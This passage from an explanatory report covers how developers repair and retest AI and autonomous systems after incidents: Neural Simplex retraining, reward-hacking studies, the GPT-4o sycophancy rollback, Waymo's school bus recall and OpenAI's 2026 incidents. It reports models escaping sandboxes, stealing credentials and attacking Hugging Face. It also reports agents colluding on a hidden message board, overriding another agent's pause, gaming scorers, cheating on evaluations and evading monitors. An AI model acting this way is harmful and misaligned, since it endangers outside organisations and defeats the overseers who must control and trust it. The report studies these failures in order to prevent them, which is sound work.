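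The limit also depends on whether anyone can recover from the mistake. A driver can steer the rover back to its route, but no expert can retrieve a file that the agent has already sent. In such cases u can be as large as T, which makes the limit quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert for advice throughout.

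*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as still a standard remedy in robotics and uses a human-gated variant, HG-DAgger. A person watches the system and takes over when necessary, and her corrections become training examples. This is safer than letting a poor controller finish every trip, and it makes use of interventions that would happen anyway. But if she trusts the rover too much and steps in late, the controller will learn to correct its course late as well.

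### Learning from the backup's interventions

A backup controller can trigger the same kind of learning without a person. In the original Simplex design, the backup takes over, but the main controller doesn't learn from its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the main controller while the backup runs the system, then switches back to the main controller.

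Phan and colleagues call an action unrecoverable if it would take the system out of the backup's recoverable region within one step. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

r(s, a, s′) = r_unrecov, if a is unrecoverable;
r(s, a, s′) = r_perf(s, a, s′), otherwise.

Here r_unrecov is a penalty and r_perf measures how well the system is doing its job. Their simulated rover received −20,000 for an unrecoverable action, 10,000 for reaching its target, and −1 − 20 × (distance to the target in metres) for any other step. An ordinary step five metres from the target received −101, so the penalty for one unrecoverable action equalled the total for about 198 such steps.

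When the main controller, a neural network, proposes an unrecoverable action, the backup takes over. The network continues to propose actions in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode:

1. The network proposes an action for the current state, with some random noise added so that it tries different options.
2. A simulator predicts where that action would have led one step later.
3. The formula gives the action its reward.
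4. The state, action, predicted result and reward join a pool of training samples, and the learning algorithm updates the network.
5. The real system carries out the backup's action.

The network can therefore learn from dangerous actions that the system never carries out. Phan and colleagues got better results when they kept the samples from the network's original training and recorded new ones while the network was in control. They updated the network only while the backup was in control.

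Control returns to the network when another switch to the backup is unlikely soon. For a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the decision module simulated the retrained network for ten steps and returned control if the network proposed no unrecoverable action. For the rover, the decision module used distance. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup took over if the next step would leave an obstacle within 0.41 metres, the sum of the braking distance and safety margins. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, which is five steps at top speed, prevented rapid switching. The decision module still checks every action after the network regains control, so safety does not depend on whether the retraining worked.

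Phan and colleagues used a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart to test whether the network learns safe behaviour from the backup's substitute actions. In one version, training replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action, the network learned from the replacement, and the run continued. In the other, training penalised the network for its own unrecoverable action and then brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, they tested each policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

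The policies trained on substitute actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The policies trained with penalties proposed none and completed all 500 steps of every run. Both results held for two learning algorithms.

A likely explanation is that, with substitution, the network isn't trained on the consequences of its own choices. If the backup replaces every dangerous command and training records only the safe replacement, nothing discourages the network from giving the dangerous command again. Copying the backup can also make the network perform worse. DAgger's expert is worth copying because she does the whole job well, but a rover trained to copy an emergency brake would learn to stop.

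Phan and colleagues also compared networks before and after retraining, with the backup switched off:

| Simulated system | Runs with an unrecoverable action before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 976 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Rover | 100 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The networks for the pendulum and the pancreas had been deliberately under-trained, so the rover is the fairest test. Retraining also increased the number of runs in which the rover reached its target from 865 to 970. This took about 71,000 updates, all made while the backup was driving, whereas three million more steps of ordinary training still left 78 runs with an unrecoverable action. Like DAgger, the retraining concentrated on situations the system had reached, especially those near the edge of the recoverable region. However, the obstacles stayed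 in the same places in training and testing, so the result is weak evidence for how retraining would work in a yard where people move the pallets every day.

With the method, the network would also not have learned from the foggy-morning collision. Neither the learned controller nor the backup detected the pallets, so the decision module would not have classed the rover's last actions as unrecoverable, and the network would have received no penalty. A person would have to label the camera images before the network could learn from them.

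### When the reward teaches the fault

Developers of the software agent could also subtract points as a penalty whenever an automated checker finds another supplier's prices in an outgoing file. The agent might learn to protect confidential data, or it might learn only to avoid what the checker detects, for example by sending the prices as a picture. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A system rewarded for collecting the coin learned to run right instead of looking for it.

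Sometimes the training tasks cause the original fault. Suppose the agent had practised on tasks that gave it full marks once the supplier's server confirmed an upload. Sending the whole spreadsheet would have earned as much as preparing a proper summary, with less work. A better repair is to have the grader open the file and check that every row belongs to the right supplier.

Anthropic has found that tasks a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It therefore changed Mythos Preview's tasks after the rollback, and during its month-long freeze in April it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use.

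The freeze also addressed a different fault. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced this to several wrong settings. It now requires every task and reward to follow a common specification and uses technical measures to make the accident less likely.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a large model on 80 flawed tasks to study their effects. Models had cheated on some of these tasks in real training runs, and reviewers had identified the others as open to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies to get an answer key. In one exercise it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. The version from before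 this training never made an unauthorised attack.

The model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues conclude that the problem would be very hard to spot with ordinary behavioural tests. This is a reason to inspect the tasks as well as the finished model.

The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause severe misbehaviour, but not how much they contributed to Anthropic's real incidents. It used only tasks with known flaws, whereas ordinary training mixes flawed tasks with sound ones. It also used another language model to simulate the results of every command.

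Other experiments have produced milder effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models on various tasks that allowed cheating. The models also cheated on new tasks but did not become severely misaligned. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some cases. Repairing the tasks is worthwhile even if the milder results are more typical, because an agent that cheats on new tasks is already unreliable.

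Developers can't find every loophole, so they may also try to limit what a model learns from the ones they miss. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes changing the training instructions to request the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to write code that merely passes the tests. Cheating then counts as following instructions, and the model is less likely to cheat when nobody has asked it to. However, models still cheated after such training in experiments cited in *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*.

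Developers can also add training tasks that teach the right behaviour. Anthropic found that adding more such tasks reduced biased reasoning, the fault that had led Claude Mythos 5 to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. In a simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the added tasks may explain only part of the improvement.

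### Editing the model directly

Developers can sometimes alter the part of a model that produces a behaviour. To make a language model refuse more harmful requests, they can compare its internal activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, which they can strengthen by adjusting the weights. The adjustment also affects requests that weren't in the comparison, but it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

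The leaked spreadsheet is a poor candidate for such an edit, because the agent failed to make a check, and no single pattern obviously corresponds to that failure. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, would be more useful if the agent had memorised confidential prices during training. The usual method is to train the model to do badly on questions about those prices. This may only suppress the knowledge, in which case a different question or further training could bring it back.

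Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is easier if developers have prepared for it. Anthropic's *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to confine such knowledge to a known subset of the model's weights during training, so that developers can delete it later. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts it in modules that developers can switch on or off. Both methods require developers to decide before training which knowledge they might want to remove, so neither helps with a danger discovered only through an adverse event.

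Adding a fact is not dependable either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training models on invented documents changed what they believed only some of the time. An agent might therefore correctly state that a file still contains hidden rows and send it anyway.

### Automating the repair

Designing and testing a training repair takes researchers a lot of time. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that retrains language models with little human help to reduce a given safety failure. Chen and colleagues (August 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 more freedom to invent methods. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and compared results.

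The study measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so an agent scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one benchmark.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. All ten repairs also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. But the agents' figure came from the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

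Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Both figures come from Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in invented scenarios. Sonnet 5's figure may be too high, because it had used Petri to choose among more than 50 attempts.

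The small models followed instructions less well after each of the ten repairs, and after five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The repairs still passed the study's check for lost abilities because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop might be chance, but if the results were independent, ten drops out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. This side effect is serious for a software agent, since a repair that prevents one failure could make the agent more likely to ignore the company's other limits.

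The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retesting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. A monitor found these cases afterwards, and none produced a method that the study reported. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have evaded the monitor.

The approach needs a benchmark for the failure, so it can't repair a fault that nobody has noticed. After an adverse event, investigators would have to build this benchmark from the labelled event and its variants. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so developers may have to check for the original fault again after each later round of training.

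## How can an organisation tell whether a repair worked?

Suppose the company whose agent leaked competitors' prices has retrained it, and the rover's developers have taught its classifier to recognise pallets in fog. Both now need evidence that the fault is gone and that the repair has broken nothing else. They can replay the original event, try variants that nobody used in the repair, re-run a collection of old cases, run the new version without giving it control, and finally release it in stages. The early tests need few resources and can't hurt anyone, while the later ones show how the system behaves in real conditions.

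### Replaying the event

A replay gives the repaired system the inputs that led to the adverse event. Developers should run the same replay on the old version. If the old version doesn't fail, the replay has left out something that contributed to the failure, and a pass by the new version is little evidence that the repair worked.

The rover's developers can run the new classifier on the saved camera images and check whether it reports the pallets. Replaying the whole collision is harder because, if the new controller brakes two seconds earlier, the recording has no images of what the camera would have seen next. The developers need a simulator to continue the scene.

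A software agent can act differently each time it runs, so testing a repair takes many replays. If the old agent leaked the prices in 30 per cent of replays, an agent with a useless repair would still pass a single replay 70 per cent of the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

A good result on one event may not carry over to a similar one. Anthropic replayed its 2026 security incidents with newer models. In replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23 per cent of the time. But in replays of the internal research model's attack, Opus 5 almost always continued. Anthropic cautions that these replays covered a single turn and began with another model's actions, so they may not predict what Opus 5 would do if it had started the task itself.

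### Variants the repair has not seen

The rover's new classifier might have learned only that grey shapes in one corner of the yard are pallets. To find out, testers can move the pallets, stack them differently, or test the rover in sleet instead of fog. Similarly, they can give the agent a price list hidden in a spreadsheet's comments, or a request from a different department.

The people designing the repair shouldn't see these variants or use them to choose between repairs. Suppose developers try 50 useless repairs, each of which leaves the agent passing 60 per cent of variants, as before. If they score each repair on 100 variants and the chance errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 71 per cent, and they would release a repair that had done nothing.

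### Old cases and new mistakes

Training on new examples adjusts the same weights that a model uses for its other work, so the model can lose abilities that nobody meant to change. Developers check for this with a regression suite, a set of cases that the system should still handle correctly. The suite should include ordinary work and every past adverse event, because a later repair can bring back an old fault.

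The overall score on such a suite can hide a lot. Suppose the rover's classifier improves from 90 to 91 per cent on 1,000 images:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 40 errors but makes 30 new ones, which account for 3 per cent of all cases and a third of its errors. If most of those 30 images show people crouching, the update has made the rover more dangerous, even though the new version is more accurate. Operators who had learned where the old version failed would also get no warning about the new failures.

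Even the one-point improvement may be luck. The two versions differ on 70 images, and if each version were equally likely to be the correct one on any of these, the new version would still be right on at least 40 about one time in seven. Developers should therefore read the newly wrong cases one by one instead of relying on the total. If a model's answers vary between runs, they should also run the old version twice to see how many cases change without a repair.

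Small declines in performance are hard to detect. Suppose an agent ignored an instruction in 2 per cent of tasks before a repair and in 3 per cent afterwards. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, developers would need to test each version on about 3,800 tasks.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

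(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, developers can claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, they need

n = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 clean trials.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

A rover that makes 100 trips a day would take 300 days to complete 30,000. If its developers change the software every month, they can't just combine the trips from different months, because each version could have a different failure rate. Testing in a simulator is much faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in real use.

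The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Replaying ten foggy mornings 3,000 times each gives 30,000 results but very little information about how the system would perform on an eleventh. Running 30,000 trips in July would not support any claim about how it performs in fog.

### Running the new version without control

The new version can receive live inputs and propose actions while the old version, or a person, does the work. The rover's developers can record each time the two versions differ and check which was right. They might find, before the new controller can block the yard, that it would have stopped the rover 400 times in a week when the old one stopped it 30 times.

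Comparing the two versions can't reveal an error they share. If both miss the same pallets, their outputs match, so the developers need another way to check for pallets, such as a laser scanner or a person reviewing a sample of images.

The test also doesn't show the results of the new version's own choices. If the new version would have turned left and the old version turned right, every later image comes from the right-hand route. Similarly, if a new agent proposes to open one file and the old agent opens another, the test continues from the old agent's choice. To test whole tasks, the company can let the new agent work on a copy of the files and save its outgoing messages in a folder instead of sending them, although nobody will reply to those messages.

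### Releasing the repair in stages

Only real use tests the new version's actions together with other people's responses to them. Before the first stage, developers should decide which results will trigger a rollback. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away the first bad results.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead, because traffic and weather change too. Randomly assigning the old and repaired versions to similar rovers over the same weeks avoids this problem. The first stage of the release must also include the conditions that caused the event. If a classifier failed in fog, a release limited to sunny afternoons could run for months without testing the repair.

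### When the feedback rewards the wrong thing

Developers can test a repaired system on unseen variants of the event to check that the repair doesn't fit only the recorded case, and on old cases to find any abilities it has lost. Neither test is much use if the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour, because a faulty system will then score well. Training a model against a monitor can also mislead developers, since the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it.

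The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example of a misleading reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings are often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

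The update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' doubts, and released the update.

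The A/B test could not have corrected the training signal, because the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy. The model was sycophantic anyway, and OpenAI had not turned that section into a test that could stop a release.

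The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the problem in those first days.

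OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert testers more influence, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish known limitations with even minor updates. The sycophancy tests address a fault OpenAI now knows about, while giving testers' doubts more weight could help with faults nobody has measured yet. For that to work, someone must have the authority to delay a popular update because of those doubts.

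Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version with early tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, and another without them. The second version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

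When the difference between two versions is within the normal variation, they may be equally safe, or the test may be unable to distinguish them. More test questions would not remove the variation between training runs, and training a large model repeatedly is expensive. When the evidence is this weak, developers have to decide whether to favour safety or convenience, and both companies chose the version that people liked using.

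### Anthropic's replication test

After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. An AI auditor ran the simulation. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as break into an outside system, plant a malicious package or deceive a person. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 caused severe harm far more often than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A second set of simulations gave models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

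| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The improvement in the security exercise looks large because Mythos 5 did so badly. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than the models before Mythos 5, so Anthropic has mostly returned to its earlier level on this test. The sandbox results are better evidence of progress, since both newer models did better than all the older ones. The two tests give quite different impressions of Mythos 5.1, so either result alone would be misleading.

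Anthropic doubts that the percentages predict behaviour in real use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and nobody knows how often a model in use is given an impossible task or unclear permissions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Some clues were easy to spot, such as messages supposedly from people that read as if a language model had written them.

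The test still has some value despite this objection, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated in the original incident, and it was wrong. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated is dangerous if it can't reliably tell whether they are. But the test can't distinguish a model that would do the same on the real internet from one that correctly recognises a harmless exercise. A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic expects this to become a greater problem as models improve.

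In a third simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated company. Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating, and this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that the scenario can provoke an attack, and so can detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

Anthropic measured the effect of the training tasks that teach limits by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continuing its training with more of those tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same copy, scored about 4.1. The two versions shared most of their training, so comparing them gives better evidence of the added tasks' effect than a comparison with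 Opus 5. The evidence still comes from simulations, in which the same kind of auditor plays the rest of the world.

Anthropic has made the three scenarios part of its standard pre-release tests, which will help catch the same faults if they return. But if developers keep adjusting training until new models pass, passing will become increasingly weak evidence of how the models behave in other situations, and Anthropic will need new scenarios.

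### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows how difficult it can be to judge a repair, even after a year on the road. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 introduced the fault by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

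On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before the rollout finished, and reported no collisions. The company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

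The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles. Austin Independent School District's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August and 14 November, a rate of about 1.5 a week. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about Waymo's software updates.

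All 19 happened before the rollout was complete, so they don't show that the correction failed. But at least seven of them were not among the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. If other faults caused some of those seven, the correction may not have addressed them.

The violations continued after the rollout, so the repair had not ended the problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. By the higher count, five occurred in the roughly eight weeks after the rollout. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, and five or fewer would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The lower count is therefore only weak evidence of improvement.

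The district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Stopping at those times would have narrowed the cars' operating conditions while Waymo tested the repair, and Waymo could still have collected data with a person at the wheel. Waymo worked with the district to record different patterns of bus lights, and told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

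Replaying the original fault would not have revealed what went wrong in one later violation. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so doing better than human drivers can be a low standard. A test of Waymo's repair had to include the remote assistants as well as the software.

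In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. The regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

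The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total. The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the three months before the repair and 30 in the year after, the monthly rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.5. But if NHTSA included all 19 of Austin's early violations, there must have been at least 20 later ones, far more than the five the district had reported by mid-January.

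Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later software improvements may explain this, but schools also close for much of the summer, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first known case of the original fault, in September 2025, led to none. Waymo could give a clearer answer by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they have passed. If they had met 3,000 and passed none, the rule for clean trials would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000.

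## What do two OpenAI cases of 2026 show about the whole process?

Waymo kept its cars in service while it tested its repair, whereas OpenAI withdrew a faulty language model in 2026 until it had tested the changes. OpenAI published its account of that case on 20 July. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face about a week earlier.

### A model that posted its results in public

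OpenAI had designed the withdrawn model to work on its own for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging tool, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and found one.

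OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method, and six later record entries cited it. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not have reversed it with a rollback.

In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

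OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and let users see more clearly what the model was doing. It also trained the model to remember instructions and added its trajectory monitor.

When OpenAI replayed past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. However, OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, the share of actions caught before and after the repair, or the number of false alarms. The replays also varied, so the model may not have attempted the same actions each time. Even if the monitor had caught 20 out of 20 dangerous actions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

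OpenAI's judgement that the missed actions were of low severity is also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but the action is less clearly of low severity if judged by the harm it could have caused.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion.

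Despite these gaps, OpenAI noticed the failures while use was still limited, withdrew access, made changes and tested them before restoring access. It had taken less care with the security evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on those evaluations.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

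Those evaluations used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
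| 12–26 May | In training runs, left each other notes on the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both around 26 May, but training continued |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service and scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, blocked known weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed security evaluations |
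| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff responded to an alert, stopped the tests, linked the agents to Hugging Face and disclosed the attack |

The response on 5 July came closest to preventing the attack. Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage and reported the weakness to the company that makes the software. But they treated the event as a security hole and did not find out why agents with separate tasks were working together. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the board was, although staff elsewhere in the company had seen agents using one in May.

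Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. If OpenAI had first run the same agents for a few days against a sealed copy of the service, it might have discovered that the repair was inadequate.

In the attack, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its staff connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already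 replaced two of those credentials.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. By 14:43, agents were reading stored passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* puts the total at 956, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A pause under OpenAI's later half-hour rule would have come about two hours before 14:43.

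Over the following days, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the evaluation and cut off access to the main model involved. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used that family of models. On 29 July they found another version still running, which suggests that they had no complete list of what to stop.

### Why the agents kept going

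An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to their tasks, persistence and training.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

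(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. The longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in. There, they also adopted goals from each other. One agent noted in its reasoning that an attack on a real company was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on.

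Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the attack, and this evidence doesn't prove that they caused it.

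If they did, missing the warning in May was especially harmful. The research model was in training while agents had a message board and internet access, so training could reward it for using them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes this as a way for a long-running escape to become a learned habit. Stopping the training in May would have closed the security hole and kept the model from practising the escape.

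OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, and the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

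The distinction affects which fix would work. Better protection for the answer keys would not have stopped agents that already had the answers. Telling the agents to use the intended method was not enough either, because they put great effort into making it look as if they had.

### The action plan and two claims about it

OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, has four parts:

1. Security and containment. OpenAI is restricting network access, running high-risk code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, and using its own models to search for weaknesses.
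2. Monitoring. Every training run or evaluation in which a model uses tools must have a monitor that examines its reasoning, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. Alignment. Graders will assess how a model completes a task, and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. New training tasks teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
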